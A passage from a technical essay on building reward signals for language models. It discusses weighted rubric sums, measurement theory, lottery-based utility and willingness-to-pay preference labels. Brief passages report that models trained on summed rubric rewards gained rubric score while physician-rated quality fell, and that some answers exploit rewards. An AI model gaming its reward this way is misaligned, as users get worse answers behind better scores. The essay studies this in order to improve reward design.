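Some developers now build rewards directly as sums over attributes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the standard method. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a prompt, and each criterion has a weight. A language model acts as judge and checks whether the answer meets each one. The reward is

(w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In an alternative method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), summing or averaging is still the default. The same paper finds a further problem when the judge gives graded scores instead of 0 or 1. The gap between the judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion can differ from one criterion to another, so criteria with equal weights can contribute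 unequal gains.

A weighted sum assumes preferential independence, whatever the weights. In the database example, it rewards the correct script even when the instruction is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) calls this kind of error false credit and addresses it with a graph showing which criteria are prerequisites for others. A criterion's credit then depends on whether its prerequisites hold.

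*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested such sums on medical advice. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the summed reward. Its score on the kind of rubric it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria, which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

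Training with the same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, brought the physicians' score to 34.9. A single judgement of the whole rubric brought it to 36.7, while changing the sum's weights left it at 25.3. This is indirect evidence against independence, because wrong weights can also make a sum fail and the researchers tried only one reweighting. But the grouped reward makes the value of each criterion depend on the others, which no sum can do, and it helped when reweighting did not. The harm from summing also varies by subject. In writing tasks, training on a summed reward raised the corresponding score by 16 points, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

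*CARE* (2026) keeps the sum but multiplies it by a veto term, which is 0 if the answer violates any hard constraint and 1 otherwise. The paper uses the veto against answers that exploit the reward. In the database example, a veto on wrong instructions would correctly give the script no value when it comes with one. But every answer that violates a constraint scores 0, so an answer with a slightly misleading instruction gets the same score as one whose instruction erases the database.

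## How far can comparisons among finitely many texts fix the scale?

Connectedness guarantees a cardinal scale, but a set that isn't connected may still have one. Suppose a labeller takes a few answers to one prompt and ranks every gain from one answer to another by size, in a transitive order. Whether people can do this reliably is a separate question. What could we infer from this ranking about the distances between the answers?

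We can learn very little about the scale from a complete ranking of the gains among three answers. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 give the same ranking as scores of 0, 1 and 100, so the upper step could be twice as large as the lower one or 99 times as large.

### A ranking that no scores fit

With four answers, there may be no measurable utility at all. Suppose a labeller prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and ranks the six gains like this, from largest to smallest:

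a over d, b over d, a over c, a over b, c over d, b over c.

The reversed pairs are losses, ranked in the reverse order. The ranking satisfies all three of Caldini's axioms. Consistency (A1) holds because a better answer is always a larger gain over the same alternative. Crossover (A2) concerns only ties, and the only ties here are trivial, such as the tie between a over a and b over b. Closedness (A3) excludes nothing when the alternatives are texts.

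But no scores fit the ranking. The labeller finds the gain from d to b larger than the gain from c to a, and the gain from b to a larger than the gain from d to c. If score differences matched these judgements, the two gains going from d to a through b would add up to more than the two gains going through c. But both sums must equal a's score minus d's score.

The parent in Gerasimou's example ranked the gains among four schools in a way that no scores could reproduce, but her ranking violated concatenation. The ranking here satisfies both concatenation and reversal, the conditions in Wakker's theorem. For concatenation, we compare the upper part of one route with the upper part of the other, and the lower part with the lower part. The contradiction appears only when we compare an upper part with a lower part.

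On a connected space, there would be another alternative, e, for which e over d ties with a over b. Since a over b is a larger gain than c over d, e must be better than c. Crossover implies that a over e ties with b over d. But a over e is smaller than a over c, because e is better than c, and a over c is smaller than b over d, so a over e can't tie with b over d. With only four texts there is no such e, so the axioms don't rule out these contradictory comparisons.

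### Scott's conditions

A finite set needs stronger conditions, which Dana Scott supplied in 1964. *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968) states them using two equally long lists of gains. Each text appears as the text gained as often in one list as in the other, and the same holds for the text given up. The score differences in the two lists then have the same total, whatever the scores are. So the gains in the first list cannot all be at least as large as the gains in the same positions in the second, with at least one strictly larger. The four answers break this rule with lists of length three.

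| First list | Second list | Labeller's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | c over d | First is larger |
| c over a | d over b | First is larger (a smaller loss) |
| d over d | a over a | Tie |

Both lists gain a, c and d and give up a, b and d. A complete difference order on a finite set has a measurable utility exactly when it satisfies reversal and passes this test for lists of every length. This is because a finite system of linear inequalities either has a solution or contains inequalities that can be combined to give 0 > 0. A pair of lists that fails the test is such a combination.

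Checking every group of texts up to a fixed size does not guarantee that scores exist for the whole set. *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (Scott and Suppes, 1958) describes ten objects in two groups of five. The four steps inside the lower group match the four steps inside the upper group in size, though in a different order, but the lower group spans less than the upper one. No scores fit all ten objects, although scores exist for any nine of them. Scott and Suppes construct similar examples that are arbitrarily large. A preference order is much easier to check because looking at three objects at a time is enough, as Suppes points out in *Measurement*. A developer who tested a ranking of gains on small groups of answers could find scores that fit every group even if no scores fit the whole ranking.

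Wakker remarks that there is no straightforward way to test an infinite sequence of conditions. But for a particular ranking, we can skip the conditions and solve the inequalities by computer. A hundred answers have 4,950 gains between them, so a complete ranking of the gains gives 4,949 inequalities or equations in 100 unknown scores. This is a small problem for linear programming.

### The region of possible scales

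A small change to the four-answer ranking allows scores to fit it. If the labeller ranks the preference for a over c as stronger than the preference for b over d, and changes nothing else, the scores 9, 5, 3 and 0 fit, and so do 100, 52, 27 and 0.

To find all the scales that fit, we can set the zero and the unit by fixing d at 0 and a at 1. The ranking then confines the unknown scores of b and c to a triangle in which b lies between 0.5 and 0.67 and c between 0.25 and 0.5. In general, N answers leave N − 2 unknown scores, and the labeller's judgements confine them to a region of a space with N − 2 dimensions. Adapting the test of meaningfulness from Suppes and Zinnes, we can say that a claim about strength of preference is warranted if it is true everywhere in that region.

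| Claim | Scores 9, 5, 3, 0 | Scores 100, 52, 27, 0 | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b is a larger gain than c over d | True | True | Yes |
| a over b is less than twice c over d | True (1.33 times) | True (1.78 times) | Yes |
| a over b is more than 1.5 times c over d | False | True | No |

The claim in the middle row holds in the whole region because a over b is a smaller gain than b over d, which is the sum of b over c and c over d, and b over c is smaller than c over d. So the labeller's ranking supports a numerical bound, although the labeller never gave a number. For larger sets of texts, we can find such bounds by linear programming, taking c over d as the unit and computing the smallest and largest values of a over b that the ranking allows.

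If the ranking has no ties between different gains, the region never shrinks to a point, because a small enough change to any score keeps every strict inequality true. Fishburn therefore describes the scale on a finite set as unique only up to changes that preserve the order of the differences. Scott and Suppes call the situation "quite hopeless" because no simple formula turns one such scale into another. That seems too pessimistic if we only want bounds.

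The bounds tighten when the set contains answers at known distances. Suppose eleven answers are evenly spaced, with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Ordinary preferences then place any other answer in this range within an interval 0.1 wide. Asking which of its two neighbours it is closer to narrows the interval to 0.05. The eleven answers can't narrow it further, because all the distances between them are multiples of 0.1.

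This precision is relative to the whole range. If an answer scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the gain from that answer to the top of the range is between 1.5 and 2.3 times the gain from the bottom to that answer. But if two answers fall in the same tenth, we learn only that they differ by less than a tenth of the range. When the range runs from dangerous medical advice to an excellent answer, every difference in wording might fit within one tenth.

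### Scales fixed by exact ties

Each independent tie removes one unknown, which a strict inequality can't do. *Unique finite difference measurement*, a 1988 paper by Fishburn, Helen Marcus-Roberts and Fred Roberts, studies the case where the ties leave only the unit free. In *Two-Sided Generalized Fibonacci Sequences*, Fishburn, Odlyzko and Roberts state that for n + 1 objects, which have n gaps between neighbours, n − 1 independent ties with a solution in positive numbers fix all the gaps up to a common factor.

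Their example has five objects, and so four gaps. From the bottom up, the ties are:

- gap 1 equals gap 2;
- gaps 2 and 3 together equal gap 4;
- gaps 1 and 2 together equal gaps 3 and 4 together.

If gaps 1 and 2 are each 2 units and gap 3 is g, then gap 4 is 2 + g. The last tie gives 4 = 2 + 2g, so g is 1. The gaps are 2, 2, 1 and 3, and the objects score 0, 2, 4, 5 and 8. Five texts with these ties would have a true cardinal scale without a continuum of texts or equal spacing between their scores.

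Many other spacings work. One family starts with a single gap of 1 and repeatedly adds a gap at either end, equal to the total of one or more gaps next to it. Fishburn and colleagues count 14 such spacings with four gaps and more than seven million with ten. (The spacing 2, 2, 1, 3 does not even belong to this family.)

The number of objects limits how unequal the gaps can be. *Integer solutions to interval linear equations and unique measurement* (Fishburn, 2001) proves a bound which implies that, if ties fix the scale of N objects exactly, the gaps add up to at most 2^(N−2) when written in lowest whole numbers. For five objects the limit is 8, which the example reaches. Suppose a labeller thinks that correcting dangerous medical advice is a thousand times as large a gain as correcting a spelling error. Establishing this ratio by ties alone would take at least twelve texts, because the limit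 is 512 for eleven texts and 1,024 for twelve. Twelve could be enough if each text after the second improved on the previous one by as much as that one improved on the worst, because the range would then double ten times.

An arbitrary collection of answers may not contain even one exact tie between different gains, so the measurer would have to write answers and adjust them until the labeller called the gains equal. Even then, the labeller may call two gains equal only because they can't tell the difference. If each tie in the chain of twelve could be wrong by 5 percent, the final ratio could be anything from about 795 to 1,311 instead of 1,024. The scale would no longer be exact, but it would still show that the medical correction matters hundreds of times more than the spelling one.

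### Many texts, approximate positions

With enough texts, the measurer doesn't need exact ties. The relevant theory is that of ordinal embedding, also called non-metric multidimensional scaling, which is the problem of finding positions in space that reproduce people's comparisons of distances. Psychologists mostly apply it to judgements of similarity, in several dimensions. For strength of preference, the space is a line, each text's position is its score, and the preference order determines which end of the line has the higher scores.

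Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, study comparisons among three items, which ask whether one item is closer to a second or to a third. On a line with a known preference order, the only informative case is the one in which the first item lies between the others, and the question is then which of two adjoining gains is larger. They assume that the items include both ends of a range from 0 to 1, that every point in the range lies within α of some item, and that all the answers are correct. Any two scales that fit the answers then agree, once we line up their ends, to within

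2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2).

The proof uses an approximate version of the halving used to score Anna's days of leave. The lowest text above the middle of the range is closer to the top than to the bottom, so it must score at least 0.5 on every scale that fits. Because the texts are dense, it can't be far above 0.5 on the original scale. The same argument then applies to each half, each quarter and so on, and each round adds a small error. Repeating the argument with top and bottom swapped gives upper bounds on the scores.

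| Largest gap between neighbouring texts | Fewest texts needed | Guaranteed error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.013 |

For eleven texts the guarantee is nearly worthless, but about a hundred well-spread texts bring the error below a tenth. These worst-case figures are not unrealistically pessimistic, because Ellenberg and Jain show that some arrangements leave an error that shrinks hardly any faster than the gaps between texts. They build these arrangements from sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. No text lies exactly halfway between two others, so every score can shift a little without changing the answer to any comparison.

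Comparing any gain with any other gain gives a better rate. In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) proves that the error is then at most a constant times the largest gap, without the logarithm, though the introduction gives no value for the constant. His theorems assume that the items fill a bounded, connected and open region ever more densely. We therefore have to assume connectedness again, but this time of the range of quality from which the texts come. This is more believable than assuming it of the texts themselves, but it also requires the sample to fill that range.

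Only a small fraction of the possible comparisons may be needed. A hundred texts allow 161,700 informative comparisons of adjoining gains and over 12 million comparisons of any two gains. According to *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016), a random selection whose size grows like n log n for n texts on a line is enough to recover accurately whatever the full set of comparisons could determine. Arias-Castro shows that if comparisons are built around a few fixed landmarks, slightly more than a constant number per text is enough for the error to vanish as the number of texts grows. These results suggest that a hundred texts would need hundreds or thousands of judgements rather than millions, although neither result includes the constants.

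Large gaps are a more serious obstacle, as they were for jobs that offer either at most 1 day of leave or at least 36. Ellenberg and Jain liken the problem to asking people about the similarity of words when half the words are colours and half are animals. People will reliably say that red is more like blue than like bird, but their answers don't determine whether bird is ten times as far from red as blue is. Answers with and without a dangerous error may form two such groups, and the distance between them can't be fixed unless something connects them. In Gonzales's additive scales, for instance, the sizes of the jumps in safety are determined once the best answer at each level of safety is at least as good as the worst answer at the next.

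### Borrowing steps from other prompts

Preference datasets have far fewer than a hundred graded answers per prompt. Where each prompt has just two answers, even a perfect ranking of the gains would fix only their order, not their ratios. Suppose a labeller ranked the gains from a thousand such prompts. No gain would be part of another, so no sums would constrain their sizes, and we could cube every score difference without contradicting the ranking. A third answer to each prompt would add a constraint, because the gain from worst to best must equal the sum of the gains from worst to middle and from middle to best.

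Comparisons across prompts could also supply missing midpoints, such as the one between naming the edible mushroom and naming the poisonous one. Answers about the dose of a medicine are finely graded, since they can be wrong by any number of milligrams. Suppose the labeller finds the mushroom gain as large as the gain from some wrong dose to the right one, and finds a third dose halfway between those two. The gain from the wrong dose to the third dose is then half the mushroom gain, and no halfway answer about mushrooms is needed. A few prompts with finely graded answers could be used to measure gains on many prompts that have only two or three answers.

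Weighing a mushroom against a dose is a harder question for the labeller because the two sides share no item. Ellenberg and Jain prefer comparisons that share an item because people find it easier to say whether red is more like purple or more like green than to say which pair is more alike, red and green or a cow and a fish.

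## Can lotteries over answers supply the missing continuum?

There may be no answer exactly halfway between naming the edible mushroom and naming the poisonous one. But a user could receive one of the two at random, with any probability of getting the right one. Such a lottery is a probability distribution over answers. An answer given with certainty is a lottery with all its probability on that answer.

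The lotteries over the answers to a prompt form a connected set, although the answers themselves do not. Any two lotteries are joined by an unbroken path that gradually shifts probability from the first to the second. If the set split into two open parts, a path from one part to the other would have to cross between them at some point. That point could belong to neither part, because an open part containing it would also contain the points just before and after it on the path. The set is also topologically separable, because lotteries over finitely many answers with rational probabilities come arbitrarily close to all the others.

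The measurable utility theorem would therefore apply to lotteries if a labeller could rank the gains from moving from one lottery to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 approach requires only that the labeller say which of two lotteries is better.

### Utility from odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out their theorem with four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are familiar from the measurable utility theorem, but here they apply to the ranking of lotteries. The other two are:

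- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank the lotteries by expected utility, the average of some function u over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The function u is unique up to positive affine maps, so it gives a cardinal scale.

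Suppose a labeller is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of C. If we give C the value 0 and A the value 1, then B has the value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. On this scale, the gain from B to A is 1.5 times the gain from C to B. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would place B a third of the way from C to A. They therefore imply indifference at a 33 percent chance of A, which a single question can contradict. A complete ranking of the gains among the three answers could have shown only that the gain from B to A is larger than the gain from C to B. Lottery choices can bound the ratio of these gains even without an exact tie. If the labeller clearly prefers B when the chance of A is 35 percent and clearly prefers the lottery when it is 45 percent, the ratio lies between 1.2 and 1.9.

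Lotteries can also measure very unequal gains with few texts. Let A be free of mistakes, B contain a spelling error and C contain dangerous medical advice. If correcting the advice is a thousand times as large a gain as correcting the spelling, the labeller will be indifferent between B and a lottery with about a 99.9 percent chance of A and a 0.1 percent chance of C. With exact ties between gains, we needed at least twelve texts to establish that ratio. However, the labeller now has to tell a 0.1 percent risk of C from a 0.2 percent risk, because indifference at 0.2 percent would imply a ratio about half as large.

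Continuity excludes the editor for whom one dangerous error outweighs any number of useful examples. She would prefer an answer with one example to a lottery that offers two examples with even the slightest chance of a dangerous error. Closedness could not exclude her when the alternatives were only texts. Perhaps few people really have such preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many people think they would never risk their life for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. An editor who publishes an answer after checking it twice instead of a hundred times also accepts a small risk of error.

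People violate independence more readily. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which the encyclopedia presents with a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 34u($2,400) to exceed 33u($2,500) + u($0) and the second requires the opposite.

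### Language models as lotteries

A language model is a lottery over answers to each prompt, because it gives every possible answer a probability and the user receives one draw. Whitfill and Slocum therefore study preferences over whole models. They assume these preferences are the developer's, which sets aside the problem of combining different people's preferences. Mixing two models means taking a weighted average of their answer probabilities for each prompt.

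Their Theorem A.1 is the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. A developer's preferences over models satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a reward r for which the developer ranks models by

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that model π gives answer y to prompt x. They derive this from the theory of choice under uncertainty, with prompts in the role of states of the world. That theory often adds the assumption that an outcome has the same worth in every state. They leave it out, since an answer that suits one prompt may be useless for another.

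The sum over prompts follows from independence. Suppose a model can answer each of two prompts well or badly. An even mixture of a model that answers only the first well and a model that answers only the second well gives each prompt a good answer half the time. So does an even mixture of a model that answers both well and a model that answers both badly. This framework treats the two mixtures as the same model, so their utilities must be equal. A good answer to the first prompt therefore adds the same utility whether or not the model answers the second well. A developer could reasonably disagree, because if one dangerous answer is enough to ruin a product's reputation, a second does less harm.

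The formula has no separate term for how often users send a prompt, so r has to include that frequency. A better answer to a common prompt then has a larger reward difference than an equally strong improvement on a rare one. Even a correct r of this kind measures how much an improvement matters to the developer overall, which depends on the prompt's frequency as well as on how strongly anyone prefers one answer to the other.

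By Theorem A.2, two rewards represent the same preferences over models exactly when one equals a·r(x, y) + b(x), where r is the other reward and a is greater than 0. The term b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, as it can in Bradley–Terry training, but the scale factor a is the same for all prompts, so we can compare a gain on one prompt with a gain on another.

Ordinary preference labels cannot supply this common unit. Whitfill and Slocum prove (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm using only such labels can always select the developer's most preferred available model. The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second to a question about style. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but weigh the prompts differently.

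| Developer | Gain from the better medical answer | Gain from the better style answer | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | First |
| Second | 1 | 10 | Second |

Both developers would give the same labels, however many answers they compared. An algorithm given only the labels must therefore choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that alignment needs cardinal feedback, but their proof shows more specifically that the algorithm lacks comparisons across prompts, which could be purely ordinal. The two developers in the proof agree about all lotteries over answers to the same prompt, so they share a cardinal scale within each prompt. Knowing that B is 0.4 of the way from C to A would therefore not help the algorithm. By Theorems A.1 and A.2, a complete ranking of models from better to worse determines r up to the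 unit and the constants, without anyone reporting a strength of preference.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that earn a reward at each step. In their Theorem 3.12, a labeller compares lotteries over complete runs from a starting state and prefers the one with the higher expected return. These comparisons determine the rewards as precisely as noisy choices between complete runs do, except that they don't fix the unit. Using lotteries requires an assumption about how labellers treat risk instead of one about how they make mistakes.

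### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Suppose a labeller feels that B is exactly halfway between C and A, but would give up B only for a lottery with at least a 70 percent chance of A, and C otherwise. The lottery scale puts B at 0.7, which makes the gain from C to B about 2.3 times the gain from B to A, even though the labeller feels the two gains are equal. The 0.7 may accurately predict the labeller's choices between lotteries, but it combines strength of preference with a dislike of gambling.

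Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, separate the two influences with two functions. Differences in the value function v, a measurable utility, represent strength of preference between outcomes that are certain. The utility function u, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, represents choices under risk. Economists usually call people risk averse if they would trade a lottery for less than its average payoff. Dyer and Sarin instead compare the accepted amount with the midpoint in strength of preference.

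Anna's value for x days of leave is √x, so 4 days is halfway in value between 0 and 16 days for her, while the average of 0 and 16 is 8. The table lists four amounts that she might find exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 16 days.

| Certain amount | Compared with the average (8 days) | Compared with her midpoint (4 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | Risk neutral | Risk seeking |
| 6 days | Risk averse | Risk seeking |
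| 4 days | Risk averse | Risk neutral |
| 2 days | Risk averse | Risk averse |

The two scales agree only at 4 days. At 6 days Anna looks cautious by the usual standard, although she takes more risk than her strengths of preference alone would explain. Texts have no quantity to average, so only the comparison in the last column applies to them.

If the labeller's attitude to risk is regular enough, we can correct for it. Dyer and Sarin report an argument by David Bell and Howard Raiffa that a rational person's risk attitude, measured relative to v, should be constant. Unless that attitude is neutral, u is then an exponential function of v with a single parameter. If v runs from 0 to 1, the parameter is about 1.7 for the labeller who demands a 70 percent chance of A. An answer at 0.42 on the lottery scale would then be a quarter of the way up the strength scale. One direct judgement of a midpoint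 would be enough to convert the whole scale.

Dyer and Sarin also conjecture that a person's relative risk attitude is the same whatever the gamble is about. They suggest measuring it on something easy to ask about, such as the cost of a car, and applying it to something harder, such as the car's appearance. One could try the same with texts by estimating the correction from finely graded answers about doses and applying it to the mushroom question. Both steps assume regularities that would need to be tested in labellers.

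### Should the two scales agree?

John Harsanyi denied that any correction is needed. He argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others. In that case, a person's preference for A over B is at least as strong as their preference for C over D exactly when they find an even chance of A or D at least as good as an even chance of B or C. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this equivalence because the axioms for strength of preference do not mention risk.

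Sarin found that the identification holds if and only if a person's ranking of gains under one outcome of chance does not depend on what the other outcomes would bring. This condition separates the two camps. Suppose a coin decides which answer a user receives. A person must then rank the possible improvements to the heads answer the same way whether tails would bring a good answer or a dangerous one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not imply this condition, which resembles the additive separability that Davidson noticed in the experiment with household appliances.

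According to Wakker's *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (1994), most theorists since the 1950s have held that utilities derived from lotteries are valid only for choices between lotteries. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa labelled the claim that these utilities measure strength of preference "Fallacy 3". Wakker still hopes for a single scale. He compares utility to mass, which became central to physics only when different methods of measuring it gave the same result.

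His defence allows for caution about risk but attributes part of it to how people weight probabilities. The labeller who demands a 70 percent chance of A may give that chance a weight of only 0.5, as if it were an even chance. B is then halfway up a single utility scale used for both strength of preference and choices under risk. The tie at 70 percent fits this account and Dyer and Sarin's equally well, so telling them apart requires other judgements.

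According to Qin and Shubik's Theorem 3, if a person's choices between lotteries give a utility u, and the person's comparisons of gains satisfy Shapley's axioms, then differences in u also represent the gains. As stated, this is false. Shapley's theorem provides some increasing function of u whose differences represent the gains. In their proof, Qin and Shubik assume that this function is a positive affine map of u because both rank the lotteries correctly. But u is unique up to such a map only among functions that value each lottery at the average value of its outcomes, and the function for gains need not do so. If u runs from 0 to 1, the function could be the square of u. Shapley's axioms would still hold, but an answer halfway up the lottery scale would be only a quarter of the way up the scale for strength of preference.

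The theorem becomes true if we also assume that two even-chance lotteries tie exactly when the corresponding gains tie. Qin and Shubik discuss this assumption, which is Harsanyi's identification restricted to ties, in a remark. They find the link between risk and intensity attractive as a norm but suspect that it fails in practice.

### Measuring both scales in the same people

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared the two scales for money in 47 economics students. One method used choices between lotteries. Starting from 5,000 French francs (about 830 US dollars), they looked for an amount t that made two lotteries equally good to the student. The first gave a one-third chance of t and otherwise 1,000 francs. The second gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The improvement from 5,000 to t therefore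 makes up for receiving 1,000 francs less in the other two-thirds of cases. They then replaced 5,000 with t and looked for a higher amount in the same way. Every step makes up for the same loss at the same odds, so all steps are equal in utility, however the student weights a one-third chance.

The other method involved no chance. The students judged which amount was as large a gain over the previous one as the first step had been, much as Anna did with days of leave.

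| Step | Average amount from lotteries, in francs | Average amount from direct comparison of gains, in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the lotteries) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The averages did not differ significantly at any step, but the direct comparisons gave somewhat higher amounts throughout, with a gap of 12 percent at the last step. The students' answers varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

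Another 34-person test, with students from the same group, showed how a lottery scale can go wrong. The students named the certain amount they considered as good as a two-thirds chance of the top amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. Expected utility theory predicts an amount two thirds of the way up the scale, at step 4, or about 18,000 francs, but the average answer was 13,329 francs. When the chance of the top amount was one third, the average was 10,011 francs, not significantly different from the predicted step 2.

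Abdellaoui and colleagues explain the discrepancy with prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities before averaging. Earlier experiments had found that people on average treat a two-thirds chance like a chance of about 51 percent, but treat a one-third chance as roughly one-third. With these weights, the differences between the methods were no longer significant. This supports Wakker's hope for a single scale, at least for group averages. But the amounts were hypothetical, and the data were too noisy to show whether the two scales agree for each student.

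Lotteries work less well for texts than for money. The main lottery method keeps the odds fixed and adjusts the amount, so it works however people weight probabilities. Texts often can't be adjusted finely enough, so the measurer has to adjust the odds instead, and the weighting then affects the result. Suppose a labeller finds B exactly as good as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B's utility is 0.67 under expected utility theory but 0.51 under average probability weights.

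### What labellers would have to judge

To place several answers to one prompt on a lottery scale, a labeller would choose between one answer for certain and a lottery over the best and worst answers, with the odds adjusted until the labeller is indifferent. Putting different prompts on a common unit requires choices across prompts, such as between correcting the spelling in one answer for certain and correcting the medical advice in another with some probability. If the labeller is indifferent when that probability is 0.1 percent, the medical correction is a thousand times as large a gain, assuming expected utility. A dataset of a thousand prompts with two answers each would need 999 such points of indifference, all of them across prompts.

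A 40 percent chance of a good answer is a gamble for one user, but when a model answers the same question for thousands of people, about 40 percent of them get the good answer. A labeller who avoids gambles on behalf of one person might judge differently if the question were worded as how many people should get each answer.

Labellers could also use lotteries to report strength of preference without relying on expected utility. For the mushroom question, the measurer would look for the lottery that makes the gain from the poisonous name to the lottery equal to the gain from the lottery to the edible name. If that lottery gives a 70 percent chance of the edible name, then it is halfway between the two names in strength of preference, whatever the labeller's attitude to risk. The labeller can then say whether "I can't tell" is better or worse than the lottery. If the comparisons satisfy the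 axioms of the measurable utility theorem, connectedness guarantees that every midpoint the construction needs exists. The drawback is that the labeller must again compare the sizes of gains, now with a lottery at one or both ends of each gain.

Whitfill and Slocum leave ratings based on lottery choices to future work and collect willingness to pay instead. In one experiment, they also asked labellers to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts. These choices involve comparisons across prompts, which a common unit requires, but the researchers did not vary the odds to find the point at which labellers were indifferent. They estimate that a single comparison of full-sized models might take a labeller weeks.

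## Can people report strength of preference directly?

We can infer strength of preference from choice frequencies only if we know how people make mistakes, and from choices between lotteries only if we know how people treat risk. It seems simpler to ask labellers how much better one answer is than another.

We can treat people's reports of preference strength as amounts or use them only to rank the differences between answers. Suppose a labeller would pay $1 to get answer B instead of C, $1 to get A instead of B, and $1.40 to get A instead of C. The amounts are inconsistent, because two gains of $1 should add up to $2, but the ranking they give is consistent. A over C is the largest gain and the other two tie, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit. The measurable utility theorem requires only the ranking, but a ranking fixes the scale only when there are enough suitable answers. Amounts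 would fix the scale without that condition if people could report them correctly.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 pairs of answers to prompts from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. Five labellers chose the better answer in each pair and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They said that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better answer. For part of the dataset, instead of entering a price, they rated each gain relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

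The two examples in the paper look sensible. One labeller entered a high value of 6.34 for a full answer to a question about data structures when the alternative was only a spreadsheet error message. The other example has a value of 0.13 for the more formal of two acceptable answers about the phrase "nuclear family".

Training then fits the score differences to the payments. If the labeller would pay w to get A instead of B, the loss is

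(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − w)².

This loss treats a payment of $5 as five times the gain of a payment of $1, which is correct only if every dollar matters equally to the labeller. Economists call this assumption quasi-linear utility. Suppose someone with $100 values the money they keep by its square root, as Anna values days of leave. They would pay $19 for a gain worth 1 to them, because √100 − √81 = 1, but $51, rather than $57, for a gain worth 3. They would pay the whole $100 for a gain worth 10, and could not pay more for a gain worth 20. The assumption is therefore reasonable for better wording, if people would pay only a few dollars for it, but much less reasonable for correcting dangerous medical advice.

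Money is also worth more to some labellers than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on a common scale only if the gains matter about equally to all of them.

The payments in this study were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research for the view that hypothetical payments are usually not very different from real ones. If every labeller exaggerated every payment by half, the ratios between payments would stay the same, but they would be wrong if people exaggerated some gains more than others. In *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014) asked people to state in money how strongly they preferred one lottery to another. Despite extensive work on the questions, the stated amounts were systematically too high compared with people's later choices.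 With this bias, someone might report a preference worth £3 but switch to the other lottery once the preferred one costs £2 more.

### What the payments added

Whitfill and Slocum used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability. They trained one model on the labels and another on the payments, then compared both models' score differences with payments held back from training. The model trained on payments had a 55.92 percent lower squared error. They argue that the two errors would have been similar if the payments had been pure noise.

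This does not follow, because only one of the models was trained to minimise squared error. Suppose payment sizes were unrelated to the texts. The model trained on payments would learn to predict the average payment for every better answer, and its error would equal the variance of the payment sizes. A second model whose score differences had the same average and variance as the payments, but no relation to them, would have twice that error. The first model's error would then be 50 percent lower even though neither model measured strength of preference. The observed reduction is somewhat larger than 50 percent, which is weak evidence that the payments contain more than noise.

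Whitfill and Slocum also object to the Bradley–Terry model because the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the Bradley–Terry model describes how judgements of a single pair vary. The distribution of payments across pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers included.

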